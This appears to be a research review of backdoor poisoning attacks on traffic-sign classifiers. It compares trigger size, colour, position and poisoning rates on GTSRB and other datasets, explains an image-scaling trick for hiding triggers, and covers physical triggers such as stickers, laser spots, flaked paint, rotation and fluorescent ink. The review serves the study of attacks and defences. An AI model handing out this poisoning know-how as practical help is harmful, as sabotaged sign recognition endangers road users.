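The GTSRB test set has no driving sequence. Its makers shuffled the images and removed the track information so that contestants could not infer one frame's class from its neighbours. An experimenter therefore can't use it to test whether a trigger still works when a system like Edge-TSR votes over successive frames. The training images are still in ordered tracks of 30 frames per sign, so holding back some of those tracks would allow a rough test. The test images are also not fully independent of one another.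 Stallkamp and colleagues found that one overexposed priority-road sign accounted for more than 15% of the errors made by the best system in the 2011 competition.

Many experiments draw the trigger at a fixed place in every crop, such as a corner. GTSRB's crops are rectangular and include a margin, while most of the signs are round or triangular, so a shape in the corner may fall on the sky beside the sign, where a sticker could not be attached. The dataset records a box around each sign but not the sign's angle, and the same is true of the U.S. dataset that Gu and colleagues used. Software that draws the shape after resizing also adds sharp edges to a blurred photograph. That contrast may be easier for a network to learn than a real sticker, which the camera would blur along with the rest of the scene.

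The GTSRB images also show only German signs, photographed by day in 2010, so tests on them don't measure whether a yellow sticker works as a trigger under headlights or on signs introduced since.

GTSRB has become so easy that it no longer shows small differences in clean accuracy. People who classified the test images averaged 98.84%, and the best system of 2011, a committee of neural networks, reached 99.46%. The top entry in the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results* is 99.71%, which leaves about 37 errors. When a backdoor paper reports almost no loss of clean accuracy, the loss is often only a handful of images. With 5% of the data poisoned, the dirty-label attack lowered the clean accuracy of Reif and colleagues' network from 97.14% to 97.08%, or by about eight images. Accuracy was 95.14% with 10% poisoned and 96.28% with 20%. The extra poison is unlikely to have raised accuracy,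 so chance differences between training runs probably account for about a percentage point.

Researchers may also tune their methods to the test set. During the online round of the 2011 competition, some teams submitted so many entries that the organisers imposed a limit of ten, according to the news page of the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*. The labels of the final test set have been public since August 2011, so a researcher can adjust a trigger until it does well on those 12,630 images.

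### Signs from other countries, and signs from a computer

Testing on other datasets can show whether a result depends on German signs. The counts below come from Zhao and colleagues, except those for the synthetic German set.

| Dataset | Signs from | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS | Sweden | 20 | 5,582 |
| LISA | United States | 47 | 7,855 |
| GTSRB | Germany | 43 | 51,839 |
| BelgiumTS | Belgium | 62 | 7,125 |
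| CTSRD | China | 58 | 5,998 |
| Synset Signset Germany | Germany (computer-generated) | 211 | 105,500 |
| TS-1M | Worldwide | 454 | 1,267,558 |

CTSRD appears to be a version of the Chinese collection that other papers call TSRD. In *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (2019), Rehman, Ekelhart and Mayer ran an early systematic test of backdoors on more than one sign dataset.

The four small national sets test attacks under different conditions from GTSRB because they have fewer training images as well as different-looking signs. The Belgian set has 4,575 training images, an average of 74 per class, while GTSRB averages 912 per class. Poisoning 1% of the training set therefore means about 46 images in the Belgian set and 392 in GTSRB. If an attack fails on the Belgian set at the same poisoning rate, the reason may be that too few training images contained the trigger.

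Pavlitska and colleagues used a common reduced version of LISA, with only the 16 most frequent classes and 6,834 images, a fifth of them for testing. All eight of their networks scored above 99% on it, and the best two reached 99.85%, or about two errors each. LISA includes night scenes, which GTSRB lacks, but this version is no better than GTSRB for detecting a small loss of clean accuracy.

*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of images rendered from 3D scenes, with 500 images for each of 211 sign classes. The classes include signs that Germany introduced in 2020. A generative network, trained on more than 200 worn signs, adds scratches, dirt and faded colours, and some of the patches it works from are rectangles that represent old stickers. The renderer then varies the light, camera angle and shadows, and the dataset records the settings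 for every image.

Those records could help researchers study backdoors. An experimenter could put a trigger on the surface of the virtual sign, where it would tilt, darken and blur with the sign, and then change one setting at a time to see when the trigger stops working. This isn't possible with GTSRB, because nobody can film the same signs again in different light or weather. However, the simulation doesn't reproduce the way real signs reflect headlights back to the driver, so it would be a poor guide to how a sticker works at night.

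TS-1M, the 2026 benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, is much larger and harder than GTSRB. It has separate tests for unclear images, for rare classes and for regions that the network did not see in training. The region test could help test whether a backdoor learned on one country's signs also works on another's, which GTSRB can't do. The team also used its recogniser on the road, to build maps with traffic rules attached rather than to look for backdoors. The image count needs some caution because it includes artificially altered copies and images from older datasets, including GTSRB.

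### The same few networks

A result also depends on the network, but Pavlitska and colleagues found that papers on adversarial stickers kept attacking the same two classifiers from Eykholt and colleagues, one trained on LISA and the other on GTSRB. Because each network came with its own dataset, it was impossible to tell whether the network or the data contributed more to an attack's success.

They separated the two by training eight networks on each dataset: both designs, a third network made for signs, and five general-purpose image networks. Then they computed adversarial patterns for stop signs and 30 km/h signs. The general-purpose networks were mostly harder to fool than the usual ones, and two of them, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both the subtle and the conspicuous patterns.

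The team also tested the three sign networks by printing the altered stop signs, pinning them to a white wall and moving a camera towards them. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the network reported the attacker's chosen class.

| Network | LISA, subtle pattern | LISA, conspicuous pattern | GTSRB, subtle pattern | GTSRB, conspicuous pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual LISA network | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.71 | 39.14 |
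| The usual GTSRB network | 52.01 | 61.0 | 2.71 | 4.62 |
| Third sign network | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The usual LISA network, trained on LISA, is the easiest target in the table. The same design trained on GTSRB almost always resisted the subtle pattern. The attack would look devastating in a paper that tested only the first combination and might look minor in one that tested only the second. The tests used single printed signs in front of a wall, so the exact percentages mean little, but a swing from 100% to under 2% is hard to dismiss.

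The finding doesn't apply directly to backdoors, because a network that resists adversarial stickers may still learn a backdoor as well as a weaker one, or better. Weak baselines therefore don't necessarily exaggerate the danger of backdoors, but they do leave it unclear how far a result applies to networks other than the one tested. Reif and colleagues, for instance, compared eight network variants on clean signs, including the widely used ResNet50 and VGG19, but ran their local-trigger attacks only on the variant with the highest clean accuracy.

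Studies of defences also rely heavily on a few datasets. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, over 73% had been evaluated on MNIST's handwritten digits or the small photographs of CIFAR-10, mostly against simple visible patches. The reviewers tested a selection of defences in more than 3,000 experiments, using four network designs and three datasets, and found that the same defence could do well in one setting and badly in another. A defence that removes a yellow-square backdoor from a digit classifier therefore still needs to be tested on road signs.

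## What the shape's size, colour, position and labels change

The three triggers that Gu and colleagues tested on road signs differed in colour and form but were similar in size and position, and the poisoned images always had changed labels. To measure how much each of these choices matters, an experimenter has to vary it and keep the others fixed.

### Six backdoors for one pair of signs

Milakovic's thesis *Backdoor defenses* (2021) compares triggers on GTSRB. Milakovic trained a small network to misread 120 km/h signs as stop signs, increasing the number of poisoned images until the backdoor worked. The triggers were a square of 2 by 2 pixels, four coloured pixels in a different arrangement, and a square of 4 by 4 pixels. All three were placed near the middle of the cropped image, on the sign itself, where a real sticker could go.

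| Trigger | Poisoned images | Share of whole training set (%) | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, 2 by 2, deliberately weak | 14 | 0.04 | 51.48 | 94.67 |
| Yellow square, 2 by 2 | 52 | 0.15 | 99.26 | 95.76 |
| Yellow pattern, 4 pixels | 44 | 0.12 | 100.00 | 95.35 |
| Yellow square, 4 by 4 | 29 | 0.08 | 97.41 | 92.99 |
| White square, 2 by 2 | 258 | 0.73 | 95.19 | 95.57 |
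| White pattern, 4 pixels | 258 | 0.73 | 98.89 | 96.47 |

The thesis gives its poisoning rates, from 2% to 27%, as shares of one class. Fifty-two poisoned pictures in a training set of 35,288 were enough for an almost perfect backdoor. But the attacker wanted only one kind of sign misread, and a trigger that has to work on all 43 classes may well need more of them.

Small differences in the table mean little. Every success rate is a multiple of 1/270, so the test probably used 270 images, and each image changes the rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Clean accuracy must also vary a good deal by chance. The network without a backdoor scored 97.21%, and accuracy was four points lower with 29 altered images but less than one point lower with 258.

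### Size

The attack needed 29 poisoned images with the 16-pixel yellow square and 52 with the four-pixel one. This is expected, since the larger square is easier to detect, but it is only one comparison, and the two success rates differed slightly.

Much better evidence on size comes from a group around Stjepan Picek, who also co-wrote the GTSRB study by Reif and colleagues. For *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*, Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks, five for each combination of settings. They used images from MNIST (digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes), none of which is a road-sign dataset. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the whole training set by drawing a square 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image and changing the label.

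A few pixels in the trigger's width could decide whether the backdoor worked. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a ResNet's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 40% to more than 90% when the square grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width. Abad and colleagues had enlarged the images to 128 pixels wide, so the square grew from about 8 pixels to 10. In another CIFAR-10 setting, the same increase raised GoogLeNet's ASR from about 10% to more than 80%. The 10% is equivalent to zero, because the researchers counted test images that already belonged to the target class, which made up a tenth of the total.

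They conclude that size influenced success more than the poisoning rate did. This is probably partly because they started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and, in most cases, retrained little beyond the last layer. If the frozen layers barely respond to a tiny square, adding poisoned images can't change that, but enlarging the square can. A network trained on signs from scratch can learn to detect a small shape, which may be why four pixels were enough for Milakovic.

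The results for AlexNet, an older network, fit this explanation. When Abad and colleagues retrained only its last layer, the ASR was close to zero. The backdoor began to work only when they retrained all of its classification layers. VGG, the network with the most neurons, was usually the easiest to attack. Truong et al., in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, also found that success varied widely with the network, the trigger pattern and the methods used against overfitting. No single minimum size for the shape therefore applies to every sign recogniser.

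### Colour and form

White triggers needed 258 poisoned images on GTSRB, about five times as many as yellow ones of the same size. Milakovic concludes that colour matters but does not explain why. Contrast is a likely reason. The face of a German speed-limit sign and the letters on a stop sign are already white, so four more white pixels in the middle add little that ordinary signs lack, while yellow is much rarer on those signs.

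The same effect is clearer with digits. When Abad and colleagues put black squares in the corners of MNIST images, which are already black, the backdoor mostly failed, but white squares in the same corners worked. On photographs, which have no single background colour, the outcome also depended on the network. With very small squares and 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, GoogLeNet's ASR was about 10% for black and almost 90% for white. On TinyImageNet, a randomly generated green did better than black or white.

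The effect of shape is harder to judge, because four pixels can't form many distinct shapes. On GTSRB, the white pattern worked on ten more of the 270 test images than the white square, and the yellow pattern needed eight fewer poisoned images than the yellow square, but either difference could be due to chance.

### Position

Sign crops, digits and CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles all have their subject in the middle. On the digits and CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found no noticeable difference between corners. Squares narrower than 8% of the image did worse in the middle, where they overlap the subject, but this difference disappeared at 8%. On TinyImageNet, squares worked in the middle and mostly failed in the corners. The team suggests that this is because the subjects of its photographs are not centred, though it isn't obvious why that should make corners so much worse.

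No trigger position was best in every case, and neither Milakovic nor Reif and colleagues compared positions on signs while holding everything else fixed. Milakovic's trigger worked well enough in the middle of the sign. On a road, the detector's box may shift the sign within the crop from one frame to the next, which would make it more important whether the network learned the trigger in one fixed place or in many.

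### Poisoning rate

More poisoned images usually make the attack more successful, but most of the gain comes within a narrow range. The small yellow square's success rate rose from 51% with 14 images to 99% with 52, which left almost no room for improvement.

That range depends heavily on how visible the trigger is. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) used a text of 500 characters as the trigger and hid it in tiny changes to the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed 4% of the training images for an ASR of 96.6%. On GTSRB, it needed 22% for 95.11%. That would be more than 8,000 of GTSRB's training images, compared with a few dozen for a visible yellow square. The two attacks had different aims, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but an invisible trigger clearly requires poisoning a larger share of the data. Longer texts reduced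 the share needed, since they change more of the image.

Loss of clean accuracy does little to limit the attack. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell by less than one point in almost every case and by about two points in the worst case.

### A trigger that appears when the image shrinks

Reif and colleagues tried to hide a plain, visible shape from anyone checking the training data. They exploited the step that resizes each image for the classifier. A person inspecting the dataset sees the large version, while the network receives the small one.

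In the experiment, each image shrank from 800 by 800 pixels to 64 by 64. The simplest resizing method, nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel at regular intervals, here every 12.5 pixels. It copies only 4,096 of the 640,000 pixels, or 0.64%, and the rest have no effect on the result.

Suppose the attacker wants the small image to contain a yellow patch of 8 by 8 pixels. They only have to recolour the 64 pixels in the large photograph that the software will copy for that area. These yellow dots are 12 or 13 pixels apart, and a viewer does not notice them at normal magnification. When the software shrinks the photograph, it discards the pixels between the dots, leaving the dots side by side as a solid yellow patch.

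Reif and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\min_{\Delta} \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\text{scale}(S + \Delta) - T\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

Here $S$ is the large original photograph, $T$ is the small picture that the attacker wants the network to receive, and $\Delta$ is the change made to $S$. The first part keeps $\Delta$ as small as possible. The second requires every pixel of the shrunken result to lie within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the matching pixel in $T$. The attacker can choose any picture as $T$, such as a photograph of a different sign, but for a backdoor it is the same sign with a coloured patch.

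The trick can hide different kinds of trigger. The team also used it to hide a slight warping of the whole image and a second picture blended over the first. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the warping had a success rate of 96.09% and the blended picture 99.81%.

An attacker has to know or work out the developer's scaling method and target size. Other methods are harder to exploit. Averaging all the pixels in each area, for example, would mix a single yellow dot with about 155 unchanged neighbours, leaving almost no yellow. Reif (2024) lists this kind of averaging among the robust methods in *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification*, a longer report on the same experiments. Reif adds that cropping the images before resizing is also likely to spoil the attack, because it changes the ratio between the image's sizes before and after scaling.

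GTSRB's original crops are too small to hide much in, so the team had to enlarge every image to 800 by 800 before poisoning it. Reducing even the largest original crop to 64 by 64 would keep about one pixel in ten, so a yellow patch hidden in it would show up as a dense grid of dots, which is much easier to notice. The hiding part of the study therefore applies more to collections of large photographs than to the sign dataset it used.

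The regular spacing of the dots also leaves traces in an image's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly patterns repeat at each spacing. Reif and colleagues found irregularities in the spectra of attacked images, but also in those of harmless images that had already been shrunk. They give examples but no rates of correct or false alarms.

### Yellow shapes with changed labels

For their dirty-label attack, Reif and colleagues wanted a trigger that a real sticker could later replace. Their software drew a yellow rectangle or ellipse on each image, varying its exact form, size, shade and position at random to imitate changes in light and viewpoint. It then changed the image's label to "100 km/h". They trained a network with eight convolutional layers on 108,828 images, including rotated and cropped copies.

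With 5% of the whole training set poisoned, the ASR was 99.03% and clean accuracy was 97.08%, so the network evidently learned the trigger despite its variation. With 70% poisoned, the ASR was 99.92% and clean accuracy was still 92.32%. The team did not test rates below 5%, so the results don't show the lowest rate that would have worked.

The resizing trick hides the shape but not the changed labels, which are more conspicuous. The 100 km/h class had only about 3,600 training images. Poisoning 5% of the training set would add some 5,300 pictures of other signs to that class, so nearly three in five of its images would show the wrong sign.

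A better scaling method does not fully undo the damage either. Reif points out that even if the yellow patch never appears, the wrong labels remain and still disrupt the training, though less precisely.

The backdoor was slightly less reliable on one class, the priority-road sign, which is a yellow diamond. Reif and colleagues explain that the network sometimes could not tell the yellow trigger from the sign itself. A black square in a black corner has the same problem. The training data probably added to the confusion with the yellow sign, since they contained many clean, correctly labelled priority-road signs with a large yellow area. To fit those, the network had to learn that yellow in the middle of the picture does not always mean 100 km/h.

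Reif also used Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. The coloured areas followed the sign's own lines and symbols when there was no trigger, but moved to the yellow patch when there was one. This happened even on real 100 km/h signs, where the digits alone would have led to the same answer, so the network had apparently learned two separate ways to reach it. This evidence comes from a handful of example images.

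### A green rectangle with correct labels

For their clean-label attack, Reif and colleagues added a green rectangle of fixed size, shade and position to some of the 100 km/h signs, and again hid it in the large version of the image. They did not change any labels or any signs of other classes. At test time, they put the rectangle on signs of every class and counted how many the network classified as 100 km/h.

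A network can learn to rely on a green rectangle even when the signs carrying it are correctly labelled. The digits are enough to classify a 100 km/h sign, but the rectangle appears only on 100 km/h signs in the training data, so it predicts the label perfectly, and using it lowers the loss a little further. If enough training images contain the rectangle, the network gives it enough weight to override the digits on another sign.

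| Share of the 100 km/h class poisoned (%) | Share of the whole training set (%) | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 22.9 | 96.5 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 79.3 | 96.5 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 93.5 | 95.7 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| 70 | 2.31 | 99.9 | 96.6 |

Thirty percent of one class is about 1,080 images, or 1% of the whole set. The ASR rises most steeply, more than tripling, as the poisoned share of the class goes from 5% to 10%. Clean accuracy shows no trend.

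The clean-label attack did slightly better with 1.65% of the set poisoned than the dirty-label attack did with 5%, but this doesn't refute NIST's view that clean-label attacks need more poisoned images. The two attacks are not comparable, because the green rectangle was identical in every image and the yellow shapes varied. The dirty-label attack might also have worked just as well with far less than 5%.

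The team also tested an attack it called clean-label, which used the resizing trick to exchange all the images of two classes, priority road and yield. The full-size images matched their labels, but after shrinking, every image labelled yield showed a priority-road sign, and vice versa. The trained network confused the two classes in more than 98% of cases. Because it was trained on wrong labels and confuses the signs without a trigger, this is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The attack is also not well hidden, since clean accuracy fell from 97.14% to 84.94% and testing the two classes separately would have shown that the network got almost every image wrong.

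### Faint stripes, six years earlier

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, had already tried a clean-label attack on GTSRB with a very different trigger. They laid faint vertical stripes over the whole picture by adding a wave to the brightness of each column of pixels:

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the row and column, $m$ is the image's width, $f$ is the number of waves that fit across it and $\Delta$ is their strength. With six waves across 32 pixels, the stripes repeat about every five pixels. At a training strength of 20 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, they were almost invisible.

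Clean-label poisoning aims to make the network treat the trigger as sufficient for the target class but not necessary. If too few images of that class contain the trigger, the network doesn't learn it. If too many do, the network may rely on it and fail to recognise clean signs of that class. Barni and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class, about 200 images, in a dataset reduced to GTSRB's 16 largest classes. Clean accuracy stayed above 95% for every class.

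The stripes could be stronger at test time than in training, because hiding the trigger matters more in the dataset than in a single test image. Conference slides by Kallas (2019) give the percentage success rate for each strength.

| Target class | Strength 20 | Strength 30 | Strength 40 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speed limit | 73 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| Another speed limit | 39 | 62 | 76 | 87 |
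| A prohibition sign | 52 | 71 | 83 | 93 |
| A danger sign | 26 | 48 | 60 | 78 |

These rates overstate the attack's overall success, since each is an average over only the seven classes on which it worked best. With the stripes at their training strength, three of the four backdoors failed about half the time or more even on those classes. Raising the share of poisoned images did not help much, but the choice of trigger mattered. A smooth change in brightness from left to right had worked on handwritten digits, yet on signs the network could not distinguish it from the texture of the photographs.

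Barni and colleagues conclude that clean-label attacks must poison about ten times as large a share of samples as attacks that change labels, for which they cite 1% to 4%. Their own figures are shares of one class, but the cited 1% to 4% may be shares of a whole training set. If so, most of the difference disappears, because 20% of one digit is only about 2% of MNIST.

They also trained one network with two triggers, a six-wave pattern for a speed limit and a three-wave pattern for a prohibition sign. At strength 40, the triggers succeeded in 80% and 56% of cases respectively on the best seven classes, so the network responded to the spacing of the stripes as well as to their presence.

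Such stripes cover the background as well as the sign, so an attacker can't just stick them on the sign and would have to alter the image between the camera and the network. Reif therefore lists this attack among those that don't work on raw photographs.

### Real stickers, and which colour counts

Reif and colleagues connected a network trained with 5% dirty-label poisoning to a sign detector and tested the system on photographs of real traffic signs, with and without stickers. It correctly read signs with no sticker and signs with pink or green stickers, but it read signs with a yellow sticker as 100 km/h.

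The pink and green stickers are a useful control, since they suggest that the yellow one did not cause the error just by covering part of the sign. The test shows that a sticker can set off this backdoor, and the paper describes the effect as reliable in different light and from different angles and distances. But it doesn't report how many signs, stickers or photographs the team used, or how often the trigger failed, so readers can't work out a success rate.

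The team repeated the test with the clean-label network and its green trigger. A green sticker also worked, but its shade had to be close to the trained one and its position roughly the same. The likely reason is that this network was trained on one rectangle in one spot, while the other was trained on yellow shapes of many shades, sizes and positions. The two networks also differed in how their labels were poisoned, so the comparison doesn't prove this. A trigger that tolerates more variation is easier to use on a road, but harmless yellow stickers are also more likely to set it off, and repeated misreadings might lead someone to the backdoor.

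Green had no effect on the network trained on yellow but worked on the network trained on green. An attacker can train almost any colour as a trigger, but the trained network then responds to the colour it was trained on. Yellow, green and white have all worked on GTSRB, though white took about five times as many poisoned images as yellow, and a colour that blends into the sign may fail. The tests with pink and green stickers don't show whether a network trained on yellow would also respond to a closer colour, such as orange or the faded yellow of a sticker bleached by the sun. If a tester sticks a pink square on a sign and the network still classifies the sign correctly, that rules out a pink trigger of about that size but gives very little information about a yellow one.

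## What happens when the drawn shape becomes a real sticker

Reif and colleagues showed that a real yellow sticker can activate a backdoor trained with drawn shapes, but they published no success rate. Other teams put physical triggers on real signs, photographed the signs and ran the photos through backdoored models. Most of their success rates were above 90%. How well those rates apply on the road depends on how the sticker appears on camera and how many different signs the teams photographed.

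### How many pixels a sticker gets

The width of an object in a photograph follows from a simple formula:

$$\text{width in pixels} = \frac{\text{focal length} \times \text{real width}}{\text{distance}}$$

The focal length here is in pixels, so it depends on both the lens and the sensor. Suppose it is 2,000 pixels, and someone has stuck a 76 mm Post-it note on a sign 750 mm wide.

| Distance (m) | Width of the note (pixels) | Width of the sign (pixels) |
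|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 50 | 3 | 30 |
| 20 | 8 | 75 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 |
| 5 | 30 | 300 |

At 50 metres, the note covers about nine pixels, and the pixels at its edge mix its yellow with the sign's colour. Milakovic's drawn square worked with only four pixels, but software had set all four to exactly the right colour.

The classifier then receives a resized crop. With a 10% margin around the sign and an input of 32 by 32 pixels, the note is slightly under 3 pixels wide however close the car is. An input of 224 by 224 pixels makes it about 19 pixels wide, but at 50 metres the software has to stretch the 3 pixels that the camera recorded to fill that width. As the car approaches, a classifier with a large input therefore gains much more detail than one with a small input.

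### Angle, blur and compression

A flat sign turned away from the camera by an angle θ looks narrower by a factor of cos θ, so it loses 9% of its apparent width at 25 degrees and half at 60 degrees. The sticker narrows by the same factor, so a square one no longer looks square, but it still covers the same share of the sign.

Motion blur gets worse as the car approaches. For a car driving at speed $v$ past a sign that stands a distance $X$ to the side of its path, the sign moves across the image at roughly

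$$\frac{f X v}{Z^2}$$

pixels per second, where $f$ is the focal length and $Z$ the distance still to go. At 50 km/h, with the sign 4 metres to the side and the shutter open for 10 milliseconds, the smear is about 0.4 pixels at 50 metres, 3 pixels at 20 metres and 11 pixels at 10 metres. The note is only 15 pixels wide at 10 metres, so most of it would blend into its surroundings. In bright daylight the shutter closes much sooner and the smear shrinks in proportion. At dusk, a small sticker may be clearest somewhere in the middle of the approach.

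The camera also adjusts brightness and colour to the scene, and usually compresses the image. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each. Many cameras store colour at half the resolution of brightness, so a yellow note 3 pixels wide has only one or two colour samples across it.

### Which changes break a trigger

Two studies of face recognition tested such changes one at a time. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) started with a published network that already had a backdoor. Its trigger, a coloured square always in the same place in the picture, worked on 89% of test images. Pasquini and Böhme then altered the square before software pasted it into the pictures.

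Moving the square or covering part of it lowered the backdoor's success rate the most. Missing pixels in the inner and upper-left areas lowered the rate more than the same number missing elsewhere. Shrinking the square lowered the rate far more than enlarging it did. Adjusting its sharpness made almost no difference, and compressing the finished picture again as a JPEG usually changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A person could see every change that brought the success rate below 50%.

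Eight volunteers held printed copies of the square beside their faces in front of a webcam. The printed squares worked about as often as drawn ones in the same positions, but the network's confidence scores were generally lower. Lower confidence could matter for a sign recogniser like Edge-TSR, which takes confidence into account before it locks a label.

Pasquini and Böhme also tested a backdoored network that estimates age. Even with the trigger completely erased, it still put at least 40% of pictures in the target class. The original network had labelled only about 55% of clean pictures correctly, and after poisoning, almost all the mistakes went to the target class. A high success rate on poor photographs may therefore owe little to the trigger, unless the rate is much lower for the same scenes without it.

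Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed real objects for both training and testing. They took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers with and without seven everyday items. With a quarter of the training set poisoned, a VGG16 network gave the attacker's label to at least 98% of test pictures for six of the items: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape and a bandana. For the seventh, clip-on earrings, the figure was only 69%.

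The earrings worked poorly because they hang at the edge of the face, and the network based its answers on the middle. They were about as large as the tattoos, so size doesn't explain the result. Earrings placed on the face worked 99% of the time. Moving the bandana off the face lowered its success rate from 98% to 72%, and moving the sunglasses off lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. The team had started from networks trained on other faces and retrained only the last two layers, which probably made position matter more. I therefore expect a sticker on a sign's pole to be a poor trigger, and a tight crop of the sign would leave it out anyway.

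Wenger and colleagues also blurred and compressed the test pictures and added noise. The two largest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, kept working as triggers even when ordinary accuracy had visibly dropped. For some of the others, the attack's success rate fell along with ordinary accuracy. A Post-it note is much smaller than the digits on a speed-limit sign, so at some distances a classifier may well read the number but miss the note.

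The team poisoned some of its networks with drawn sunglasses and bandanas, and real ones then worked about as well as drawn ones. So an attacker does not need photographs of the real object, but the drawn version has to prepare the network for variation in the real object. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, by Dao, Doan and Wong, explains that a drawn pattern can be identical in every image, so a network can memorise it, whereas a real object such as a tennis ball changes in size, position, light and colour between photographs, so the network has to learn something more general.

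### Laser spots on Chinese street signs

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence in *LASERGUIDER* that variation matters on signs. Their trigger is a coloured spot from a laser pointer, which an attacker can switch on from a distance. They drew spots on 5% of 16,130 training images of Chinese signs and changed the labels to "stop and yield". Then one person pointed a laser at real signs from more than 30 metres away while another used a phone to take 676 photographs of the signs, with red, green or blue spots, from 5 to 30 metres.

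When the software always drew the spot in the centre of the sign, the real spots worked less than 40% of the time on the main network, a ResNet-34. The team varied the drawn spot's position, its size, its opacity and whether it had a bright centre, and position made the biggest difference. On another network, GoogLeNet, drawing the spot in random positions raised success from 40.7% to 81.5% for red and from 48.1% to 83.8% for green. With all four settings tuned, the ResNet-34 gave the attacker's label to 90.5% of photographs with red spots, 93.2% with green and 95.3% with blue, while a network without a backdoor never gave that label.

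Those rates are probably a little too high, because the team tried more than 30 values for each colour and chose the settings that worked best on the same photographs. Picking the best of so many could add a few percentage points by luck, but luck could hardly explain a rise from under 40% to over 90%.

The attack failed with some spots because they were too bright or too dim. One overexposed blue spot looked like the slanted arrow on a "motor vehicle lane" sign, and the network gave that label instead of the attacker's. When Xu and colleagues replaced 10 to 50 of the drawn training images with photographs of real spots, the attack succeeded less often. They suggest that drawn spots cover a wider range of appearances because software can vary them more easily.

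### Chipped paint and tilted signs

In *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, a 2025 conference paper, Jiang, Li and colleagues chose a trigger that looks like paint flaking from the edge of a sign. Their software finds the sign's outline from its colours and edges, adds white pixels along that outline, and changes the label. They poisoned 5% of the training set this way, imitated the flaking paint on ten real signs, and took 1,000 photographs.

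| Training data | Network | Success with drawn chips (%) | Success with real chips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | ResNet50 | 99.70 | 93.5 |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 99.21 | 91.7 |
| TSRD (Chinese signs) | ResNet50 | 96.32 | 92.9 |
| TSRD (Chinese signs) | VGG16 | 96.07 | 91.5 |

In the first row, the score fell by about six points, which means the failure rate rose about twentyfold, from 0.3% to 6.5%. An almost perfect digital score was also a poor predictor of the physical one. The two GTSRB networks scored about three points higher than the Chinese-sign networks on drawn chips, but about the same on real ones.

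Jiang and colleagues do not give the distances, angles or lighting of their photographs. They also do not report the success rate when networks without the backdoor are shown the chipped signs. The table of physical results may contain a copying error, since four clean-accuracy figures for VGG16 on GTSRB are identical to those for ResNet50 on the Chinese data, though the success rates for chipped paint in those rows differ.

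In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the tilt of the sign itself as the trigger, with no added mark. This makes the study a good test of how precisely a physical angle has to match a digital one. They rotated training pictures with software and labelled them as 20 km/h limits. Then they turned one real stop sign to each chosen angle and photographed it 30 times. The table shows success rates for two of their attacks, one that poisoned only stop signs (0.05% of the whole training set) and one that poisoned signs of many classes (1%).

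| Angle | Stop signs only, digital (%) | Stop signs only, real (%) | Many classes, digital (%) | Many classes, real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 65.9 | 52.2 | 57.7 | 14.4 |
| 30° | 87.2 | 87.8 | 79.5 | 64.4 |
| 45° | 90.0 | 94.4 | 80.7 | 93.3 |
| 90° | 92.5 | 87.8 | 80.5 | 94.4 |

Large rotations still worked as triggers on real signs. The real sign was tilted but its background was upright, so the networks must have learned the tilt of the sign rather than of the whole picture. At 15 degrees, however, the second attack's success fell by three quarters. Many ordinary signs lean slightly, so the clean training images already include something close to this trigger, and an error of a few degrees in the position of the sign or camera matters more at such a small angle. White stickers on white signs have a similar weakness.

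The team then degraded the photographs of the real stop sign. The heaviest compression and noise lowered success by at most about 10%. Blur lowered it by about 30%, and further blurring made little difference. Blur would probably interfere with a small sticker more than with a tilt, which affects every edge of the sign.

### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

Two teams have painted triggers in fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a red heart on the upper half of the sign, and *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) used irregular four-sided green patches. The two papers share no authors and report separate experiments, although each presents its attack as the first of its kind. *FIGhost* shares four authors with the chipped-paint paper, so those two are not independent evidence. The Wu who led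 *FRBAT* is a different person from the Wu who led the rotation study.

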